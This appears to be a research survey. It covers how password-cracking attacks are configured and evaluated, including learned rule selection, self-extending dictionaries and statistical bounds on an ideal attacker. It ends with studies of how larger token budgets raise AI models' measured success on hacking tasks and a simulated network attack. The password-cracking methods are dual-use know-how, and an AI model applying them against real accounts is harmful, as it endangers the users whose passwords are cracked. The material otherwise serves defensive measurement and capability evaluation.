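Researchers comparing password policies need to know which policy produces stronger passwords, and may not need the exact share that an attacker would crack. Ur and colleagues therefore checked whether the choice of attack changed the ranking of their four sets, and found that it mostly did not. Basic passwords were easy to guess with every well-configured attack, and LongBasic passwords were comparatively weak against early guesses. After trillions of guesses, LongComplex passwords proved stronger than Complex ones against John the Ripper, Hashcat and the grammar. The professionals' results and the minimum guess numbers would have led to similar conclusions, although LongComplex passwords looked weaker in the first trillion guesses when measured by minimum guess number than they did against the professionals.

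This robustness does not extend to default settings, because they affect some password sets more than others. John the Ripper's default rules made about 100 million valid guesses against Basic passwords before running out, more than a thousand times as many as against Complex ones. Expert rules therefore changed the results dramatically for Complex and LongComplex, and more mildly for Basic and LongBasic. A researcher who compared policies using the defaults would have exaggerated the benefit of requiring symbols and capitals.

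Even with well-configured attacks, results for individual passwords depended heavily on which attack was used. Among passwords that John the Ripper or the grammar guessed, 51% had guess numbers that differed by more than a factor of ten between the two. The figure was 41% for the Markov model and the grammar, and 37% for the Markov model and John the Ripper. These figures understate the differences, because the researchers treated any password that an attack missed as if its next guess would have been correct. Even so, some guess numbers differed by a factor of more than a trillion. The password 1q2w3e4r5t6y7u8i, a zigzag across the top two rows of a keyboard, was John the Ripper's 29th guess for the LongBasic set, but the grammar did not guess it in 100 trillion tries.

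Two attacks can crack similar shares of a large set while disagreeing about its members, because one attack's early successes offset the other's. The offsetting fails when a study looks at passwords with a particular feature. Ur and colleagues compared how many Basic passwords each attack cracked according to the number of character types they contained:

| Attack | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
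| Markov model | 63% | 52% |
| John the Ripper | 72% | 70% |
| Grammar | 78% | 86% |

A researcher using only the Markov model would have concluded that passwords with a second character type are harder to guess, while one using only the grammar would have concluded that they are easier. Strength meters face a similar problem because they rate one password at a time. Ur and colleagues recommend using the minimum guess number for both research and strength meters.

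### Rules that suit only some words

Writing good rules takes years of practice that most researchers do not have. One way to help them is to make configurations faster to test, which *Reasoning Analytically About Password-Cracking Software* (2019) does by working backwards from the password. For example, the rule "add 2" can produce the password bat2 only from the word bat. A program can then check whether bat is in the wordlist and count the guesses that come before bat2, without generating them. This cut the time needed to estimate password strength by orders of magnitude.

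In *Reducing Bias in Modeling Real-world Password Strength via Deep Learning*, Pasquini, Cianfriglia and colleagues (2020) tried to automate the expertise. They started by observing that people choose a change to suit the word. Someone might turn jimmy into jimmy91 or why into whywhywhy, but few people would write jimmyjimmyjimmy. Standard tools instead apply every rule to every word. When the researchers ran a standard set of 77 rules on four kinds of dictionary entry, such as strings of digits and ten-character passwords, the rules that cracked many passwords with one kind did very badly with the others.

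They trained a neural network to predict which rules suit which words. For a word $w$, a rule $r$ and a set of target passwords $X$, the network estimates

$$\pi(w,r) = P(r(w) \in X)$$

which is the probability that applying the rule to the word produces one of the target passwords. To create training examples, the researchers applied every rule in a set to passwords from a LinkedIn leak and checked the results against about 400 million other leaked passwords. More than 95% of the guesses matched nothing. They repeated this for three of Hashcat's rule sets, with 3,120, 14,728 and 65,117 rules, and trained one network for each.

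During an attack, the network scores every rule for each word, and the attack applies only the rules that score above $1-\beta$. The researcher sets $\beta$. Suppose that for jimmy the network gives "add 91" a score of 0.7, "use all capitals" 0.3 and "repeat three times" 0.05. With $\beta = 0.5$, the attack tries only jimmy91. With $\beta = 0.8$, it also tries JIMMY. With $\beta = 1$, it applies every rule, like a standard attack.

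With $\beta = 0.5$, the attack typically applied only 10% to 15% of the rules to each word and still cracked nearly as many passwords. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that about 90% of the guesses in a standard attack are wasted. Standard attacks find almost the same passwords but take up to ten times as many guesses, so the waste mainly inflates guess numbers. Attackers facing a slow hash function gain most from avoiding it.

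### Attacks that learn as they run

Well-chosen rules cannot help if the dictionary lacks the right words. Pasquini and colleagues therefore added each password to the dictionary as soon as the attack cracked it, so that the rules could produce further guesses from it. In an attack on passwords from phpBB, a software website, a rule happened to turn steph into phpphp. Many of the site's users had put its name in their passwords, a habit the original dictionary did not reflect, so applying rules to phpphp cracked several more, and those led to others.

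Adding cracked passwords to the attack's dictionary nearly eliminated the effect of a poor starting dictionary in one test. A standard attack on passwords from Animoto, a video service, cracked about 15% when its dictionary was the phpBB leak, which contains only 184,389 passwords. It cracked more than 80% with a dictionary of 36 million passwords from the genealogy site MyHeritage. When the attack could add the passwords it cracked, it reached about 80% from either dictionary. As with the default rules in the 2015 study, part of the rise from 15% to 80% comes from the many extra guesses that a growing dictionary produces.

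The complete method combines the growing dictionary with the network's choice of rules. It also makes a rule easier to select after it succeeds and harder after it fails, though this adjustment had a smaller effect. Pasquini and colleagues tested the method with four dictionaries and three rule sets against four leaks. With the two larger rule sets, it cracked more passwords than any standard attack using the same rules, whichever dictionary it started from. Against RockYou, the gain was mainly in speed, as it cracked about as many passwords as the best standard attack with up to ten times fewer guesses. The exception was the phpBB dictionary with the smallest rule set, which cracked fewer passwords from a dating site than some standard attacks did.

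In a harder test, the researchers split a set of leaked passwords in half and used one half as the dictionary for a standard attack on the other, so no outside dictionary should suit the targets better. Starting from RockYou passwords, the adaptive method cracked about as many MyHeritage passwords as this attack, with better-aimed guesses. On passwords from Youku, a Chinese video site, it led for the first 100 billion guesses but had cracked fewer by the end. RockYou contains few Chinese passwords, and learning during the attack did not fully make up for that.

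The method therefore removes much of the overstatement that comes from choosing a poor dictionary. Pasquini and colleagues did not test it against professionals, so it is unknown how much of the gap measured in 2015 it would close. The method reuses cracked passwords and selects among existing rules, whereas KoreLogic's analyst wrote new rules. Pasquini and colleagues suggest automatic rule-writing for future work. The method also makes guess numbers harder to interpret, because a password's guess number depends on the other passwords in the same stolen set.

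### How settings change the ranking of attacks

Developers of newer password models have used many neural network designs and tested them on different leaks, with different maximum password lengths and numbers of guesses. In *MAYA*, Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues (2025) rebuilt six of these models and tested them under the same conditions on eight leaks, using more than 15,000 hours of computing. With 500 million guesses and passwords of up to 12 characters, the 2016 neural network cracked an average of 49% of passwords. PassGPT, which uses the same type of network as the language model GPT-2, cracked 37%, and the other four cracked between 9% and 15%.

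Several of these rankings changed with the settings. VGPT2 ranked last after a million guesses, but by 500 million it had overtaken PassGAN, an older model that gained little from extra guesses. PassGPT was second overall but narrowly beat the 2016 network on passwords of 11 or 12 characters, cracking 12.6% of them to the network's 11.6%. PassFlow did poorly when its training and test passwords came from the same leak, but it beat PassGPT when they came from countries with different languages, such as the United States and China. A developer could, even by accident, make any of these models look better by choosing a favourable test.

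More training data did not always help. The 2016 network cracked 41% of the test passwords when Corrias and colleagues trained it on 10 million LinkedIn passwords, but 36% when they trained it on 40 million. PassGPT improved steadily over the same range, from 25% to 29%. Comparing the two models only at 10 million would therefore have shown a gap more than twice as large as comparing them only at 40 million.

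Part of the gap between PassGPT and the 2016 network may come from how each produced its guesses rather than from what it had learned about passwords. The 2016 network's guesses never repeated, and the researchers sorted them from most to least probable. PassGPT generated guesses at random, and about a quarter of them were repeats.

The results for the traditional tools depended even more on such choices. Hashcat beat every model except the 2016 network on two small leaks but fell behind on larger ones. Corrias and colleagues attribute this to the order of its guesses, since it applies every rule to one word before moving to the next. With 1,000 rules, for example, 500 million guesses would cover only the first 500,000 words, however long the wordlist. They took a random sample of John the Ripper's guesses because its rules were in no useful order, and it came last among the traditional methods.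 Neither result shows how well an expert would have done with the same tool.

The same doubt applies to more recent comparisons. *PassGPT+* (2026) tests new models against Hashcat's built-in rule modes and describes this baseline as the state of the art in rule-based cracking. In the 2015 study, changing only Hashcat's rules raised the share of Complex passwords it cracked from 2% to 30%. A new model that beats Hashcat on built-in rules may be a real advance, or the baseline may have been weak.

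Corrias and colleagues also found that combining models usually helped, as it had in 2015. On average, adding PassGPT's guesses to those of the 2016 network improved results more than adding the other four models' guesses after that. On LinkedIn and RockYou, the combination was clearly better than the 2016 network alone, but on leaks from a Russian email service and a web-hosting company, combining all six models added only about one percentage point. Each added model brought up to 500 million more guesses, so the gains partly reflect the larger number of guesses.

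## How far are the best password attacks from the ceiling?

The best public attacks can fall far short of the ceiling. Blocki and Liu compared five of them with an ideal attacker on passwords from the web-hosting company 000webhost. With about 8.4 million guesses per account, each attack would crack at most 14% of the passwords, while an ideal attacker would crack at least 39.16%. Nobody can simulate the ideal attacker, so the 39.16% figure is a statistical lower bound derived from a large sample of passwords.

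### Estimating a curve that nobody can compute

Number the passwords from most to least common, with probabilities $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge p_3$ and so on. The ideal attacker's success rate within $G$ guesses is then

$$\lambda_G = p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_G$$

In *The science of guessing* (2012), Bonneau argued for measuring guessing difficulty from a very large sample instead of simulating attacks, and he collected about 70 million Yahoo passwords to do so. He trusted an estimate if smaller subsamples gave similar values. That works for the share of users who chose one of the ten most common passwords, but it fails for many longer lists. Other researchers have assumed that the share of passwords cracked grows with the number of guesses according to a simple formula known as Zipf's law. The formula predicts that 33.6 million guesses would crack at least 96% of RockYou passwords, but Blocki and Liu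 show that even an ideal attacker would crack no more than 87% with that many guesses.

Their own method requires only independent samples and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. It produces lower and upper bounds on $\lambda_G$, each with at most a 1% chance of being wrong.

### A lower bound from a split sample

Suppose a sample contains ten passwords: 123456 four times, password three times, and monkey99, sunny7 and vK8#tq2L once each. A researcher splits it at random into a dictionary part of six and a test part of four:

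- Dictionary part: 123456 (three times), password (twice), monkey99
- Test part: 123456, password, sunny7, vK8#tq2L

The researcher then attacks the test part with the passwords from the dictionary part, most common first. The first guess cracks 25% of the test part, and the second brings the total to 50%. The third and last guess, monkey99, cracks nothing.

An ideal attacker would do at least as well on average, because no list of $G$ guesses can cover more users than the $G$ most common passwords do. The dictionary's success rate is therefore a lower bound on $\lambda_G$, apart from luck in which passwords land in the test part. To allow for luck, the researcher subtracts a margin. If the dictionary cracks $h$ of the $d$ test passwords, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

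$$\lambda_G \ge \frac{h}{d} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2d}}$$

With four test passwords and a 1% chance of error, the margin is 76 percentage points, which makes the bound useless. Blocki and Liu used 25,000 test passwords, so their margin is just under one point.

The bound stops rising when the dictionary runs out. About 42.5% of the entries in the Yahoo sample are passwords that appear only once. By Good-Turing estimation, this share is roughly the chance that the next user's password is not in the sample. A dictionary built from the sample can therefore crack only about 57.5% of other users' passwords, and after subtracting the margin, the bound levels off at 56.41%.

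An attacker can get past this limit by switching to a password model after trying every dictionary entry. Any model's guesses give a valid lower bound on the ideal attacker's success rate, since no model can beat that attacker on average. For passwords from the adult site Brazzers, adding a neural network's guesses raised the bound at $10^{16}$ guesses from 58.62% to 96.34%. This helps only when the attacker can make a very large number of guesses, because the model takes many guesses to reach passwords that the dictionary missed.

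### An upper bound from observed frequencies

The upper bound uses the whole sample. In the ten-password example, the two most frequent passwords account for 70% of the entries, so the ideal attacker's first two guesses crack at most 70% of this sample. In a large sample, the share those two guesses crack will be very close to $\lambda_2$. The observed share of the two most frequent passwords, plus a small margin, is therefore an upper bound on $\lambda_2$. For the Yahoo sample, the margin is a few hundredths of a percentage point.

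This bound becomes too loose as $G$ grows. Five guesses cover the entire ten-password sample, so the bound reaches 100% even if most other users chose passwords outside the sample. Blocki and Liu give an extreme case in which every user has a random 56-bit password. Going by the observed frequencies in a sample of $2^{33}$ passwords, which is more than the number of people alive, $2^{33}$ guesses would crack everyone, but they would actually crack about one user in 8 million.

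### Linear programs for larger numbers of guesses

The number of repeats in a sample also provides evidence about the passwords it missed. If users chose evenly among a million passwords, about 184,000 of them would appear exactly twice in a sample of a million, and a million guesses would crack everyone. If users chose evenly among a trillion, a sample of the same size would probably contain one repeat or none, and a million guesses would crack one user in a million. Counting the repeats shows which case is closer to the truth.

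Blocki and Liu turn this idea into a linear program, a calculation that finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity under a set of linear constraints. The unknowns are the numbers $h_j$ of passwords that have each probability $x_j$ on a fine grid. Let $N$ be the size of the sample and $F_i$ the number of different passwords that appear in it exactly $i$ times. For each $i$ from 0 to 4, the program requires that

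$$\sum_j h_j\, x_j \Pr(\text{a password with probability } x_j \text{ appears } i \text{ times}) \approx \frac{(i+1)F_{i+1}}{N-i}$$

The left side is the expected combined probability of all passwords that appear $i$ times, and the right side estimates it from the sample. For $i=0$, the right side is $F_1/N$, the Good-Turing estimate for passwords not in the sample. The probabilities must also add up to 1, with some slack for rounding to the grid.

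Many distributions satisfy these constraints, and the true one is very probably among them. The program searches for the one with the highest $\lambda_G$, which gives an upper bound, and the one with the lowest, which gives a lower bound. The two approaches suit different numbers of guesses, as the results for Yahoo show:

| Guesses | Bounds from the split sample and observed frequencies | Bounds from linear programs |
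|---|---|---|
| 262,144 | 34.14% to 35.55% | 3.58% to 45.66% |
| 67.1 million | 56.41% to 100% | 61.76% to 77.72% |

The linear programs do badly with few guesses because their constraints mainly concern passwords that appear five times or fewer, and so provide little information about the most common ones. They do better with many guesses because they can account for passwords outside the sample.

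Estimates of the ceiling from password samples also weaken at large numbers of guesses. A sample of a million passwords would contain almost no repeats whether users chose evenly among a trillion passwords or a quadrillion, so we could not use it to tell the two cases apart. Yet a trillion guesses would crack every user's password in the first case and 0.1% of them in the second.

For RockYou, the lower bound on the ideal attacker's success depends heavily on the method used. At $1.3 \times 10^8$ guesses, it is 53.95% with an earlier method, 62.64% with the split sample and 72.70% with the linear program. The leak contains only 14.3 million different passwords, so the dictionary had no guesses left long before that point.

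### The gap between the attacks and the bound

The attack results come from *Reasoning Analytically About Password-Cracking Software*, which tested ten attacks on six password leaks. Blocki and Liu kept the strongest attack of each type: a neural network, a Markov model, a probabilistic context-free grammar, John the Ripper and Hashcat. With 8.4 million guesses on 000webhost, an ideal attacker would crack at least 2.8 times as many passwords as the best of these attacks. With 2.1 million guesses on Brazzers, the best attack would crack 42.14% of passwords and an ideal attacker at least 58.05%.

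These gaps are configuration error, because the ceiling assumes the same number of guesses as the attacks make. If the permitted configurations include every possible order of guesses, the error on 000webhost is at least 25 percentage points. It could be much larger, since 39.16% is a lower bound on the ceiling.

The gap can shrink when the guess budget is enormous. On Brazzers, an attack that tried the dictionary and then the neural network's guesses would crack at least 96.34% of passwords within $10^{16}$ guesses. An ideal attacker could therefore improve on this by less than four percentage points. The public attacks eventually guess most passwords, but they try too many unlikely ones first.

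The curve of passwords cracked against guesses made can flatten before an attack is near the ceiling. Corrias and colleagues found that extra guesses brought diminishing gains for their six models, which tended to use up the easy passwords early. A flaw in the attack can also flatten the curve. Liu and colleagues trained a grammar on passwords from the online game Battlefield Heroes and found that it gave zero probability to 43% of the test passwords, so no number of guesses would have taken it past 57%. A neural network trained on the same passwords would crack at least 84% within a trillion guesses.

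### Why pooling attacks does not solve the problem

The minimum guess number did about as well as the professionals in the 2015 comparison, but the professionals were not ideal attackers. Blocki and Liu tested the minimum guess number, using all five attacks, on passwords from the virtual-pet site Neopets. An attacker with a dictionary of other Neopets users' passwords soon outperformed it as the dictionary grew.

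This happened even though five pooled attacks with $G$ guesses each can try up to $5G$ different passwords, so together they could in principle crack more than $\lambda_G$. The minimum guess number can overstate the threat if the attacks are good and make different guesses, and it understates the threat if they all miss the same common passwords.

Attacks built from general wordlists often miss the same passwords. *Reasoning Analytically About Password-Cracking Software* identified useful words that the wordlists lacked, including "bfheros" for Battlefield Heroes and a misspelled declaration of love for Neopets. *Convergence of Password Guessing to Optimal Success Rates* (Murray and Malone, 2020) reports that the eighth most common password in the 000webhost leak was YfDbUfNjH10305070. The letters correspond to a Russian word for "navigator", and one possible explanation is that a network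 of automated accounts shared the password. An ideal attacker would try it eighth, but a model with no data from 000webhost would be unlikely to try it early, and adding four more such models would not help.

### The objection that no attacker knows the distribution

Real criminals do not have a ranked list of every password on a site. The University of Chicago lecture slides *Authentication and Access Control Part 2* list this mismatch with real-world attacks among the drawbacks of statistical measures, which also need huge samples and usually give no estimate for an individual password. Blocki and Liu accept that their lower bounds may overestimate what a real attacker would achieve.

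They defend the ideal attacker as a planning assumption. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography, designers should assume that an attacker will eventually know the whole system. For passwords, that means assuming the attacker knows their distribution. *Statistical Tools for Analyzing the Security of User Chosen Passwords*, a project page from CERIAS, a research centre at Purdue University, points out that a defender who instead relies on a particular password model is assuming that it is as good as the attacker's.

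Blocki and Liu also expect attacks to improve, and a policy based on the ceiling would not need revision each time that happened. Defences may even speed up the improvement, since slower hash functions give attackers more reason to order their guesses better.

A site can use the bounds to guide some policies without predicting which attack a criminal will use. Suppose a site like Neopets locks accounts after 128 wrong guesses and considers cutting the limit to 64. The change would protect between 0.49% and 0.58% of users from an ideal attacker, which may be too few to justify the extra lockouts. If the site instead made its hash function 32 times slower, the share of passwords cracked by an attacker who could previously make 16.7 million guesses per account would fall by 25.2 to 37.7 percentage points.

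The ideal attacker becomes less realistic as the number of guesses grows. With 100 guesses, an attacker needs to know only the 100 most common passwords, which are the easiest to learn. With 8.4 million, they would need to rank millions of passwords that each belong to only a few users.

An attacker who has some of a site's passwords can get part of the way to the ceiling. Murray and Malone took a random 1% of a leak, ranked its passwords by frequency and used them to guess everyone's. They compared the result with the best possible order of guesses for that leak. The sample never fell more than 12.5 percentage points behind on RockYou, or 12 on 000webhost. They also proved that this gap reaches zero as the sample grows, though their proof guarantees this only for samples far larger than a real leak. In practice, the gap became small much sooner, and was about 4% for a sample half the size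 of the leak from the German dating site Flirtlife.

A site's own passwords were also usually the best source of guesses for its other users' passwords. Murray and Malone drew a sample of 1,000 passwords from each of five sites' leaks and used each sample to attack all five leaks. On Computerbits, Hotmail, Flirtlife and 000webhost, the site's own sample beat the other four samples and the basic wordlist from John the Ripper.

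This evidence only partly supports treating the ideal attacker as a realistic concern. A 1% sample of 000webhost contains about 150,000 passwords, so it cannot supply the 8.4 million guesses at which the 25-point gap appears. Results for larger dictionaries suggest that sample size still matters. At 524,288 guesses on Neopets, an attacker with 10 million sample passwords would crack 10.7% more than one with a million.

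An attacker would also have to get the sample. Blocki and Liu suggest phishing, or cracking part of the stolen set first. Passwords that an attacker has already cracked are not a random sample, though, because weak passwords are cracked first, and a dictionary of them would lack many of the passwords that make the ideal attacker effective. The gap on 000webhost therefore shows how much attacks could improve, but not how much better today's criminals are than the public attacks.

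### Bounds for a particular attack

In a companion to Blocki and Liu's paper, Liu and colleagues combined their bounds on individual guess numbers into bounds on a password model's whole guessing curve.

The researcher picks a probability, such as one in a billion, and finds the share of test passwords to which the model gives at least that probability. If the share is 40%, the model will have cracked 40% of the test passwords once it has tried every guess at least that probable. The number of guesses this takes is known only within bounds. If the bounds are 50 million and 60 million, the model must have cracked no more than 40% by 50 million guesses and at least 40% by 60 million. Liu and colleagues repeated this at 100 different probabilities and added a margin of one percentage point to account for the limited number of test passwords.

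The method revealed an error in ordinary Monte Carlo estimation. At about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ guesses, the ordinary estimate of the share of test passwords guessed by the Battlefield Heroes grammar jumped to 100%, although the grammar could never guess 43% of them. The new upper bound at that point was 56%. With fewer guesses, the upper and lower bounds were mostly within five percentage points of each other.

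This precision is possible because researchers can draw as many guesses from a model as they like and look up the probability of each one. They can do neither with the true distribution of users' passwords, so the bounds on the ideal attacker are much looser.

### What the method needs

The bounds on the ideal attacker assume a fixed distribution of passwords, but passwords change over time, as Blocki and Liu found in the Yahoo data. An ideal attacker with 8,192 guesses would crack at least 16.86% of passwords on accounts five to ten years old, but at most 14.40% on accounts less than a year old. Yahoo's introduction of a six-character minimum may explain part of the difference. A ceiling calculated from an old leak may therefore be wrong for current users, and one from another site's leak may be wrong for users who speak a different language or face different password rules.

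The samples also have to be independent. The LinkedIn leak contains 177.5 million passwords but only 164.6 million email addresses, so some people's passwords probably appear more than once. Duplicates make passwords look more common than they are. Blocki and Liu's linear program found no distribution that fitted the LinkedIn data, and they rejected the sample. The other eight datasets passed this check, which catches blatant violations but cannot prove independence.

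The sample must be large as well as independent. With 10 million Yahoo passwords, the bounds were reasonably close to those from all 69 million, but with 10,000 they diverged rapidly. Most user studies are about that size or smaller, so researchers who run them still have to rely on simulated attacks. A large website could avoid the problem by sampling its own users. It would not have to store their passwords in readable form, because the upper bound and the linear programs require only the number of times each password occurs. The Yahoo data consist of such counts, with a little random noise added for privacy.

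Finally, success has to be easy to check. Each guess either matches a password or doesn't, and uses one unit of the budget, so the researcher can score any list of guesses on passwords set aside for testing. This definition of success also determines the best strategy, which is to guess the most common passwords first. Researchers need to know the best strategy to find the ceiling, even if they have a perfect description of the targets, and nobody can write down the best strategy for an AI model breaking into a computer network.

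## How much does the token budget change a model's measured capability?

A larger token budget can raise a model's score substantially or barely change it, depending on the task. McFadyen and colleagues found that ten times the usual budget raised scores on hard mathematics problems by an average of 12 percentage points, while more than 600 times the usual budget raised scores on medical questions by less than half a point. Hacking tasks are among the most sensitive to the budget. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens let the best models reliably complete hacking tasks that take an expert about 14 hours, up from about 2 hours.

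### Seven tests with higher limits

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks. They also reanalysed AISI's earlier results on two cyber tests: a set of 71 self-contained hacking tasks, in which a model must find a hidden piece of text, and The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack. In total, the seven tests covered 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model made five attempts at every task under each set of conditions.

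On the five main benchmarks, a model could use 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt and submit up to 999 answers instead of the usual one. After each answer, it was prompted to refine that answer or try a different approach. In half of these runs, the model was told only that its answer had been saved, while in the other half it was told whether the answer was right, and the attempt ended once it was. An attempt also ended if another model judged that at least three answers in a row were equivalent. Because every model summarized its older notes, the study does not show how much of the benefit of a large budget depends on that technique.

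The researchers then drew a curve of the average score against tokens used. If $s_i$ is the best score that attempt $i$ reaches, and $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens it has used when it first reaches that score, the average over $N$ attempts with a budget of $t$ tokens is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$ equals 1 if the attempt got there within $t$ tokens and 0 otherwise. If one attempt out of four succeeds after 400,000 tokens, another after 6 million and the other two never, the score is 25% at 1 million tokens and 50% at 10 million.

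Like a guessing curve, this curve can never fall, because a correct answer counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. The curve therefore applies to a user who can recognise the right answer when it appears. In the runs without feedback, solve rates were lower on most benchmarks when only the first or last answer counted.

### Gains beyond the usual budget

Raising the token budget from what evaluators typically use to the new limits produced widely different gains across benchmarks. The last column of this table divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget to make the benchmarks easier to compare.

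| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual token limit | New limit | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
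| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Relative to the increase in the token limit, scores rose almost as steeply on TerminalBench as on FrontierMath. TerminalBench's average gain was only 1.3 points, but its new limit was just 37% above the highest usual one. Some evaluators stop TerminalBench attempts after the equivalent of about 930,000 tokens, so they miss much more than 1.3 points. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

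The gains differ widely between models. On FrontierMath, the average gain is 11.7 points, with a spread of 11.0 points. There are only 12 problems, so solving one more in every attempt would raise a model's score by more than 8 points. The problems are public, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

On SWE-Bench Pro, the limit on how many answers a model could submit mattered far more than the limit on tokens. Allowing more than one answer raised the solve rate by 14.4 percentage points over first answers alone, and 90% of that gain came within four answers. An evaluator who accepts only one answer could therefore understate a model's capability on this benchmark, even with a generous token budget.

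### When the curve goes flat

To judge whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget. For a maximum budget $B$, they calculated

$$g = \frac{S(B) - S(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

which converts the gain from that doubling into points per tenfold increase. They called the remaining growth weak if $g$ was below 1, meaning that the last doubling had added less than about 0.3 points.

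By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on the 71 hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. No model levelled off on Humanity's Last Exam before the usual 64,000 tokens, though most did before 5 million. On HealthBench, all six levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

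Three of the five models tested on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it could not get any further, and Mythos Preview because it already completed most of the attack. Interpreting a flat curve therefore requires knowing how much of the attack the model completed.

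In the runs without feedback, at least 92% of attempts on every main benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers. Raising the token limit again would have made little difference to those attempts unless the researchers had also changed the stopping rule. On TerminalBench, 34.5% of attempts ran out of tokens. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) therefore treats a token budget as a maximum and reports the tokens models actually used alongside their success rates.

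### Telling the model whether it is right

Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. The models got about 24% of the questions right on their first answer. When they could answer repeatedly without feedback, they eventually reached a correct answer on about 33%. When they were told after each answer whether it was right, they reached about 50%.

The models had no tools for these questions, so they could not check an answer by running code or looking something up. Feedback signaled that they should keep looking. Successful attempts with feedback used slightly more answers on average than those without it, which suggests that feedback helped mainly by keeping models from stopping early rather than by leading them to the answer faster.

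The effect was smaller on other benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, repeated answers added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success for FrontierMath, TerminalBench or HealthBench.

Whether an evaluation should provide feedback depends on what a real attacker would know. Someone trying stolen login details finds out at once whether they work, but a person who asks a model for expert advice may have no quick way to check whether it is correct. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running a program, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions.

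Both cyber tests used feedback throughout, so it is unclear how far the cyber curves would fall without it. The feedback told the models only whether they had completed the whole task. An intruder can tell that many steps in a hacking task have worked, for example when a command opens a protected file, but may still not know whether they have found the right data.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

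An evaluator with 10 million tokens can spend them all on one attempt or split them into ten attempts of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options at each benchmark's new limit, counting a task as solved if any of the ten attempts solved it:

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
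| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Splitting a token budget across several attempts helps only if each attempt is long enough to make progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short attempts began to outperform one long attempt at a total budget of about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, they did so only at 23 million to 30 million tokens. Newer models also tended to gain less from starting again. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

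On HealthBench, one long attempt gained almost nothing after 16,000 tokens, but splitting the same budget into ten attempts raised success from 50% to 78%. A model that settles on one approach to a medical question may keep refining it, whereas a fresh attempt can take a different approach.

Some of this gain may be grading error. HealthBench scores are continuous, and for this comparison the researchers counted any score above 0.38 as a success. An AI model did the grading, and its scores often differed from those of two stronger models, with errors of more than 0.2 in each direction on about a sixth of the answers checked. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out over many answers, which is true for an average score. But a set of ten attempts counts as a success if any one of them passes, so one grade that is too high can turn ten failures into a success. The gain on Humanity's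 Last Exam is more reliable, because the same grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers on that test.

### Newer models get more from the same increase

Low limits understate progress if newer models make better use of extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues examined where the improvement came from, counting a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it at least twice. For hacking tasks of average difficulty, the probability that a task was within reach was about 49 percentage points higher for the newest model than for the oldest. The newest model also needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest to solve tasks within its reach, and it solved them more consistently.

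On the hacking tasks, the newer models' scores rose more steeply as the token budget grew, and the ranking of models by steepness almost matched their order of release. The pattern was weaker on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and there was little sign of it on the other three benchmarks. A tight limit should affect a model less if it needs fewer tokens per task, but the newer models could also attempt harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens.

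AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. An evaluator who reruns only a few tasks with a larger budget could therefore get a misleading picture of progress.

### Late successes in hacking tasks

AISI first reported the effect in March 2026, after running hacking tasks with Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Irregular used its own tasks and limited turns rather than tokens, and models' success rates also kept rising as the limit increased. Both organisations found larger gains in newer models.

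In AISI's tests, success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the token budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds roughly 5.4 percentage points. To gain another 5.4, the evaluator would have to double the budget again, from 50 million to 100 million tokens.

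Even so, with the limit at 50 million tokens, an attempt cost around \$10 on average and less than \$60 at most. A criminal interested in one target could easily afford this, but an evaluator has to pay for many tasks, models and repeated attempts, and so may have a stronger reason to stop early.

Long attacks need still larger budgets. AISI found that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens, and AISI expected larger budgets to improve performance further. The simulated network had no active defences, and the model began with access to it, so these results do not show that 100 million tokens would be enough to attack a well-defended company.

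### Time horizons and the longest tasks

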